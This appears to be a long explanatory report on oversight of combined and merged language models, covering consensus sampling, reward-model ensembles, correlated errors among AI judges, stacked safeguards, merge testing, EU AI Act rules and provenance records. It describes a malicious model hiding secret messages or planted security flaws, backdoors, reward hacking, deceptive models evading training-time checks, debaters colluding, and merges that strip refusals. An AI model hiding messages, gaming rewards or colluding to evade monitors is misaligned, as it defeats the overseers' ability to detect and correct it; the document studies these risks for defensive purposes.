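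Routing gives the best combination if the router is good, and it runs only one of the three models per request. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested how well a router can predict which model will get a question right. Among 15 current models, the best single one scored 92.3% on a mix of benchmarks, and choosing the right model every time would have given 96.7%. The best of four routers achieved 9% of that possible gain, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the others gave no gain or lowered the score. Gilestro found that routing beat averaging on hard tasks, but those models had learned clearly different skills. Recognizing a harmful request may also be easier than predicting which of several good models will make a mistake, since the harm is often evident from the request. However, a well-disguised request could fool both the router and the vetoing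 models.

### Consensus sampling

Some harms don't show in the request or the answer. A model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image, or a security flaw in a long program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that uses the probability each model assigns to an answer, without inspecting the answer. The operator has k models and assumes at least s of them are safe, but doesn't need to know which.

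1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it produce an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would give to that answer.
3. Return the answer with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest values divided by the mean of all k.
4. Otherwise, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

With k = 3 and s = 2, if the models give an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.0105/0.011, or 95%. If a malicious model gives its own tampered answer a probability of 0.9 and the other two each give it 0.001, the algorithm accepts it with probability of only 0.3%.

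The proof of safety is short. In any round, the chance of drawing a given answer is the mean of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels that mean and leaves the mean of the s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the mean over the s safest models. Adding this up over all unsafe answers and at most R rounds gives

risk ≤ R × mean risk of the s safest models

The bound holds for any set of unsafe answers, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance. For the three models in the earlier table, with R = 4, the bound is 4%, compared with 21% for averaging. It is much more useful for harms that safe models almost never cause, such as planted security flaws.

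How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each answer. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. That limit is 35% for R = 10 and 1% for R = 44, but with R = 44 the risk can rise to 44 times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, because each spreads its probability over a different set of wordings. The method is better suited to yes/no decisions and chemical formulas.

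They tested it on 30 image prompts with two ordinary sources and one that hid a fictitious credit card number in every image.

| Method | Hidden number returned | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a source at random | 33% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 0% | 37% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 0% | 23% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

This was an easy case because both ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. With 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could still be as high as 12%.

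The method also can't help if too few of the models are safe, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that assuming enough are safe is not trivial. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) in more than k − s of the models, but a single jailbreak often works on many models at once. The outputs of models fine-tuned from the same base probably overlap more than those of unrelated models, which would reduce abstention, but all of the fine-tuned models would inherit any backdoor in the base.

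*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to abstain less often. In one version, after R failed rounds, the algorithm tosses a coin and either abstains or returns one of the best-supported answers it had rejected. The proof above doesn't cover those answers.

### Reward models: averaging weights or scores

Developers also combine reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. A reward model's scores then guide the training of a language model. With enough training, the language model usually finds answers that score well but that people would not like, a problem called reward hacking. One remedy is to average the scores of several reward models, which is an output ensemble. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the reward models' weights instead.

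Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models from one pre-trained model, with different settings and data orders, and averaged their weights. The averaged model takes less compute to run than an ensemble, and they found that it is also less affected by wrong labels, which are common because human raters often disagree. Each fine-tuning run memorises different wrong labels, and averaging the weights shrinks whatever only one run has learned. Here that removes mostly errors, which averaging the models' scores did not remove. The same dilution can weaken a safety change present in only one parent model.

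On a summarisation task, a language model trained with the weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. This result does not show that averaging the weights of reward models works better than averaging their scores.

Unlike averaging scores, averaging weights requires models that share their pre-training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much shared pre-training matters for ensembles that average scores. They pre-trained the language model T5 five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two reward models with different pre-training disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new answers was best. Ensembles of separately pre-trained models guided training better than ensembles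 whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models.

Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake. Language models trained with the ensembles overused formulaic answer formats, or wrote summaries that were too short or too long, depending on the goal.

Later work supports this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging an ensemble's scores reduces reward hacking when the members' errors are unbiased, but notes that averaging can't remove mistakes the members share. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges experts within a single reward model, cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate LoRA weights resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in a final layer. This fits the idea that ensembles work better when their members are more varied.

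### How many votes a panel is worth

Overseers increasingly use language models to check other language models, and a panel of judges seems safer than one. How much safer depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If k judges have equally variable errors and every pair has a correlation of φ, the panel is worth

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. (For two judges, this is the same arithmetic that made signals fade when matched hidden units were averaged.)

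| Judges | φ = 0 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The last column uses the correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured among nine models from seven developers. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped.

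*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem with 15 models answering legal questions. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. The table combines results from the two studies.

| Task | Models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
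| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

An overseer who doesn't have the right answers can't tell which model is best, so a panel may still be the sensible choice. A low number of effective votes also doesn't mean that a panel will do worse than its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations for labelling shop products amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat each of them.

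The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't measure how often all the models fail together, which matters because no vote or router can be right when every model is wrong. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, so no way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on about 2% of the problems.

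#### Similar models as judges

Judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Agreement on a wrong answer counts, but being wrong in different ways does not. Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct ones. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since better models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for it. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a Llama model's, although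 Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend among 349 models. So an AI judge may be most likely to share the mistakes that are hardest for people to find. A judge fine-tuned from the same base as a merged model is an especially poor choice.

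Choosing a judge from another model family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim. If they do so separately at rates p and q, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

both wrong = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If two judges have error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims, they would both be wrong on 0.5% of those claims if their errors were independent, and on 5% at most. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read the models' internal values, and measured error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. At those correlations, the two judges would both be wrong on 2.9% of false claims if they came from the same family and 2.2% if they didn't. In the study's own data, shared error was only slightly lower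 across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%), and with a second type of classifier it was slightly higher. A more accurate judge from the same family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from another.

They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The overseer asks both judges about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both judges accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. If both accept only the false one, the check misses their error.

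### Shared failures among safety techniques

The same arithmetic applies to stacking safety techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would.

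Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to be aligned during training. Learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker model's labels all fit easily into current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge, which may expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering changes the numerical values inside a model that are linked to traits such as honesty. Collusion doesn't affect it, but a model that became deceptive early in training might evade it. Both techniques still depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations.

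These are the researchers' judgements, not measured failure rates, and they call the analysis exploratory. If they are right, two models trained to refuse using human ratings share five of the seven weaknesses, so letting each veto the other's outputs would add little protection where those weaknesses apply.

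## What tests of the parent models can say about the merged model

An overseer who has already tested two models might hope to approve their merge without testing it too. The reasoning would run as follows:

1. Both parents passed their safety tests.
2. The loss barrier between them is low, so the merged model performs about as well as they do.
3. The merged model is therefore about as safe as they are.

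The first two statements can both be true while the third is false.

### Where the inference breaks

Two parents can pass the same test for opposite reasons, one because it lacks the ability to help with most harmful requests and the other because it refuses most of them. If one parent complies with 90% of harmful requests but is able to help with only 10%, and the other is the reverse, each gives useful help with 9%. Averaging the rates as before gives their midpoint 50% for both, so it helps with 25% and could fail a test that both parents passed.

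The second statement depends on a single number, the loss averaged over a set of inputs. This average can change little even when the loss on a small part of the set changes a lot. In this invented example, the loss on harmful requests is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model refuses.

| Prompts | Share of the set | Loss of each parent | Loss of the merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
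| Ordinary | 99.99% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Requests for one kind of dangerous help | 0.01% | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| All | 100% | 1.9998 | 2.0003 |

The barrier between the parents is less than 0.0005, about 400 times smaller than the one that remained between the largest Pythia models after matching. Yet the merged model refuses 1% of the dangerous requests, while the parents refuse 99%.

More generally, if the loss on a share p of the inputs rises by Δ, the average rises by pΔ. If the loss doesn't fall anywhere else, a measured barrier of b therefore limits the rise on those inputs to b/p. With a barrier of 0.01 and one dangerous request in 10,000, the limit is 100, which is too high to rule out any rise of practical interest. Averaging also often lowers the loss on ordinary inputs, as in model soups, and a tiny improvement there could cancel the rise in the average.

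Measuring the loss on dangerous requests separately would require building the merged model and testing its safety, because the merged model is itself a point on the line. The overseer hoped to avoid that test, which also has to be large. If a model refuses all n requests in a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 400 requests, that limit is 0.75%, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 requests. The result would still cover only similar requests in a similar format, and format strongly affected the interactions that Zhu and colleagues measured.

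Song and Zheng warn that merged models may show unsafe behaviour that none of their parents has, and that nobody can test every possible input.

### Counting the possible merges

Testing every merge in advance is not an option either. From n fine-tuned versions of a model, a developer can merge any group of two or more. Each version is either in the group or out of it, which gives 2^n groups. Removing the empty group and the n single models leaves

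2^n − n − 1

possible merges, before anyone chooses the mixing ratios. The last column of the table counts the mixtures in which every model's weight is a multiple of 10%, so it leaves out merges of more than ten models.

| Fine-tuned versions | Groups | Mixtures in steps of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 57 | 2,997 |
| 12 | 4,083 | 352,704 |
| 20 | 1,048,555 | 20,029,990 |

Cohere's six experts can be merged in 57 different groups of two or more. One of the largest studies of its kind used twelve public fine-tunings of each base model and tried at most 76 of the 4,083 possible groups for each, or under 2%. The choice of merging method and the order of merging multiply the number of possible merged models further.

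A developer who releases one merged model has to test only that model, so this argument is weaker than it looks. The argument matters more to a company that publishes a model's weights and wants to know what others might make from them.

Some developers now search for merges automatically to cope with what Song and Zheng call the "combinatorial explosion" of configurations. Suppose a program builds 1,000 merges that each mishandle 3% of harmful requests, and tests each on 100 requests. The chance that such a model makes no mistakes is 0.97^100, or 4.8%, so about 48 of them would get a perfect score by luck. Similar merges tend to make the same mistakes, so the real number could be well above or below 48. A developer who picks the winner of a search should test it again on requests that weren't used to select it.

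### The case for relying on the parents

Parents' test results are still informative. Most merges of models with a shared base stay fairly close to their parents, and most of the safety merges in the published experiments scored between their parents. *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, a 2026 study of how to trace image generators, computes a statistical fingerprint from a set of a generator's pictures and finds that the fingerprints of merged generators also fall between those of their parents. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) argues that a language model's lineage helps predict its performance, and its sample of 143 models from the Qwen2.5-7B family includes merges. Neither study covers rare harmful behaviour, for which the numerical example above suggests that closeness on average is weak evidence.

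The tests a parent model fails may be a better guide to the merged model than the tests it passes. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) reports that adversarial prompts tuned against a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts tuned on unrelated models. That evidence comes from fine-tuning, and merging could dilute a weakness as it dilutes a skill. Still, attacks that worked on either parent, or on their shared base, are among the first to try on the merged model.

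Full retesting is also expensive, as Cohere found. Fully testing every candidate merge would eliminate much of the saving that makes merging attractive.

### Screening and certification

A quick check can save some of that work by screening out bad merges, but certifying a good one is much harder. The collapse predictor described earlier flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the 15 harmless ones. A flag was therefore a good reason to drop a merge, but passing the check only lowered the risk that a merge was destructive from 32% (7 of 22) to 12% (2 of 17). These figures probably overstate the predictor's accuracy, because the researchers used nine of the merges to set its threshold.

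Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate merges have a serious fault, and a check catches 70% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Of the 885 merges that pass, 30 would still be faulty, or about 3.4%. Safety faults would call for a much lower remaining risk than that.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The check spares the developer 115 full tests and wrongly rejects 45 sound merges, which is a worthwhile trade when there are plenty of others. But 30 of the 885 merges that pass, or 3.4%, are faulty. To get that share below 0.1%, the check would have to catch more than 99% of faulty merges. To show that it does, researchers would need to try it on about 350 faulty merges and find that it catches them all. Nobody has assembled that many, and the collapse study had seven faulty merges.

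Even when a test flags a problem, the result applies only to the merge that someone measured. The same two parents may merge successfully with a smaller coefficient or a different method.

A sensible procedure is to screen the candidates with quick tests, then run the full safety tests on the one the developer wants to use. If the merged model then fails on a prompt, running the same prompt through both parents and the base shows whether the fault is inherited or new. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, recommend keeping the original of a modified model for this kind of comparison, mainly to settle who is responsible for a harmful answer.

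### A barrier as a sign that two models work differently

Barriers may also be useful even if no one deploys the merged model. If two models score equally well on every available test, a barrier between them can be a clue that they reach their answers in different ways.

Consider a network with four weights whose output is abx + cdy, where x and y are two cues. In all the test data the cues agree, and the right output is their shared value. One model uses only the first cue (a = b = 1, c = d = 0) and the other uses only the second (a = b = 0, c = d = 1). Both answer every test question correctly, so test scores can't distinguish them. Their average has all four weights at ½. When both cues are 1, it outputs ¼ + ¼ = ½, a squared error of 0.25. This barrier reveals a difference between the models that would otherwise appear only on inputs where the cues disagree. Renumbering can't remove the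 barrier here, because each pair of weights is wired to its own cue.

The BERT text classifiers that relied on different cues were a real case of this. An overseer could use the same idea on an updated model that scores just like the version it replaces:

1. Check that the two versions share a base, or match their hidden units.
2. Measure the loss at several points on the line between them, using ordinary prompts.
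3. Do the same for two models that the developer trained in the same way with different random seeds, as a control.
4. If the barrier is clearly higher than the control's, look for prompts on which the two versions disagree.

With this method, the overseer doesn't have to guess which unusual inputs would expose the difference. But the method requires access to both sets of weights, and it can't identify what the difference is or which version is better. The control matters because mismatched units, high learning rates and narrow layers can also cause barriers.

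A low barrier is not enough to approve the new version, because two models can have a low barrier between them and still work differently. Song and Zheng write that low-loss linear connectivity implies that two models work similarly, but Lubana and colleagues, on whom they draw, did not claim this. A small change to the example shows how the implication can fail. If the output is ax + cy, one model can have a = 1 and c = 0, and the other a = 0 and c = 1. They use different cues, but their average is right whenever the cues agree, so there is no barrier. The real cases so far are also all small classifiers, not current language models.

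### How European rules treat merged models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting it and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) used to train the original.

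That threshold still applies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it and adds that most modifications will fall below it. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, sent model providers its first formal requests three weeks later.

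Merging falls far below the threshold. Averaging two models with 7 billion weights each takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or 21 billion operations. Training one of them on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The threshold is a third of that, which is more than a trillion times the number of operations in the merge.

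The guidelines justify the threshold on the grounds that anyone who uses that much compute is likely to change the model significantly. This is reasonable, but a modification that uses little compute can also change a model significantly. Adding an uncensored task vector to the 7-billion-weight Qwen model took almost no computation and made it far less safe. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could in principle treat a merge as a significant change. It is less clear that losing refusals would count as a change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, especially in a model this small.

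The guidelines mention merging in an annex on how to count compute. When someone creates a model by combining weights, the European Commission wants the compute that trained those weights included in the new model's cumulative total. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if this total exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Two separately trained models that used 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would be below this threshold, but merging them would produce a model above it. This case is mostly theoretical for now, because independently trained language models merge badly. If both models were fine-tuned from the same base, the base's training compute would presumably be counted only once.

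The guidelines don't specify whether the compute used to train the parents also counts in the one-third test. Suppose a developer merges someone else's model with a second model that took just as much compute to train. If training the second model is part of the modification, the modification used 100% of the original's compute, and the developer is probably a provider. If only the merging counts, the figure is practically zero. If the second parent is instead a lightly fine-tuned version of the first, the merge is below the threshold on either reading.

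When a company merges its own models, however, the European Commission regards the merge as part of the life of one model, like everything else the provider does to the model after its main training run. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. So a company in Cohere's position could not avoid these duties by arguing that the merged model was someone else's or that the merge was a minor change.

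Hacker and Holweg propose supplementing the compute threshold with a test of whether a modification introduces a new risk or amplifies an existing one. Their table of ways to customise a model, which ranges from writing prompts to distillation, omits merging, but the test would cover it because it is based on consequences. However, someone has to examine the modified model to know which rules apply, whereas a developer can estimate compute in advance.

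All of this could change, because the guidelines are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also describes the one-third criterion as forward-looking and says its approach may change as technology and the market develop. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* finds that it is still unclear in practice when a modifier becomes a provider.

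### Records of parentage

An overseer can use the parents' test results only if someone has recorded which models the parents are. Most public models come from Hugging Face, a website that hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Uploaders can name a base model on the model card, the page that describes the model, but this field is optional and Hugging Face doesn't verify it.

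*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that over 60% of the site's models had no model card, so at least that share had no declared parent. Fewer than 15% reported any accuracy figure. So even when a merged model's parents are known, there may be no published test results for them.

The cards that exist are patchy. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) took 2,055 models with a known base, 94% of them fine-tunings, and searched the text of their cards for the names of other models. The correct base was among those names for only 54.3%. (The cards' metadata, which may contain the base-model field, was missing from the data.)

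The record of a merged model's parents can also be correct but incomplete. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the most downloaded parent of each merged model in its dataset. This is reasonable, because listing a merge once per parent would inflate the counts. But if a popular chat model were merged with an obscure uncensored one, the record would name only the chat model.

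If the weights are public, an investigator can sometimes work out the recipe. A weighted average adds the parents' weights in fixed proportions, so the investigator can solve equations for those proportions. Suppose the base has two weights, (10, 10), the parents have (11, 10) and (10, 12), and the merged model has (10.3, 11.4). Subtracting the base leaves task vectors of (1, 0) and (0, 2) and a merged change of (0.3, 1.4), which is 0.3 of the first plus 0.7 of the second. Subtracting the base is essential in real models because their raw weights are so similar that the equations would otherwise have no stable solution.

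Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the merge proportions from a sample of the weights, reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-weight model instead of about 15 gigabytes. They checked the method on merges with published recipes. For one that used DARE with TIES, the estimated proportions were within 0.011 of the true ones. For a SLERP merge whose proportions varied from layer to layer, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.999.

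The investigator needs the right candidate parents, however, and can't include one that nobody published. A model fine-tuned from the same base as one candidate can look slightly like a merge, because adding any second parent improves the fit a little by chance. On the tool's measure of improvement, an exact merge scores close to 1, a merge with further fine-tuning about 0.4, and a non-merge of this kind about 0.25. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore call a model a merge only if it scores above 0.3, which leaves a narrow margin for merges that someone has trained further, as Cohere did.

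It would be far easier for developers to publish the recipe for each merge: the exact version of every parent and of the base, the method, the coefficients and the order of merging, along with any test results for the merged model. Merging software already needs most of this information to run. Hacker and Holweg also call for a public database of models and their modifications, which could hold these records if it allowed a model to have more than one parent.
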